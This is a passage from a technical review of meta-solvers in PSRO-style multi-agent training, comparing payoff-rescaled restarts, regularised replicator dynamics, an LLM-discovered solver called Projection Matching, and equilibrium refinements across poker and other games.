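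This method has a tuning problem similar to the choice of λ. Using the past payoffs in full can put nearly all the probability on one strategy, so Wang and colleagues divide the payoffs by a number β when they reset the weights. The best β was 2 or 5 in Kuhn poker and 50 in a four-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. They chose these values after seeing the results.

In Leduc poker, full use of the past (β = 1) worked best when the best replies were exact. When they were imperfect, it did worse than a uniform restart, and β = 50 did better than both. This gives some indirect support for early stopping, since Wang and Wellman's learned strategies were also imperfect best replies. Wang and colleagues describe regularised replicator dynamics but do not include them in their experiments.

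The broadest comparison comes from Google DeepMind's *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026). The team used a language model to rewrite the code that chooses training targets, keeping changes that reduced regret in four games. They then simplified the result into a solver called Projection Matching. At each step, the solver subtracts the unweighted average of a player's strategy payoffs from each payoff and adds the difference to that strategy's running total. It plays strategies with positive totals in proportion to those totals and returns the average mixture over the run.

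Li and colleagues tested the original and simplified solvers on 18 games, using exact best replies and exact payoffs. They compared them with equal weights, exact equilibria for two-player games, projected replicator dynamics, regret matching and α-Rank, an evolutionary ranking method. Both solvers ranked in the top three in every game and had the lowest regret in 12. The researchers also ran 1,000 random games for each tested combination of three to five players and 20 to 100 strategies. Projected replicator dynamics and the other established methods typically stopped improving before the halfway point, while the new solvers continued to improve. The baselines did not include regularised replicator dynamics.

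Projection Matching runs for 1,000 steps plus 20 for each strategy added, instead of stopping at a regret threshold. Wang and Wellman found that a regret threshold works better than a constant number of replicator updates, but they did not test a number that grows with the size of the game.

Other researchers have changed the type of equilibrium they target. In games written as a tree of moves, *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025) found that subgame-perfect equilibria, which require sensible play even after unexpected moves, led to significantly faster progress than Nash equilibria in some settings. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) tested a related refinement that also accounts for players' beliefs about hidden information. This refinement's performance relative to Nash equilibrium differed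 between the two classes of games. An exact equilibrium may therefore be a poor target partly because of how it treats situations that equilibrium play never reaches, which was one of Lanctot and colleagues' original concerns.

Some recent papers still use exact solutions. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) describes solving each two-player zero-sum empirical game by linear programming, and *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) trains its PSRO baseline against the solution of each round's matrix game.

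Projection Matching now has the stronger evidence for small games with exact payoffs and best replies, because Li and colleagues tested it on many more games, including some they had not used to develop it. The case for regularised replicator dynamics is stronger when reinforcement learning produces imperfect strategies and simulation produces noisy payoffs, as in the Leduc experiments. Li and colleagues did not test their solvers under those conditions. A direct comparison would need to include both methods, give projected replicator dynamics a substantial floor, and choose λ on separate games.
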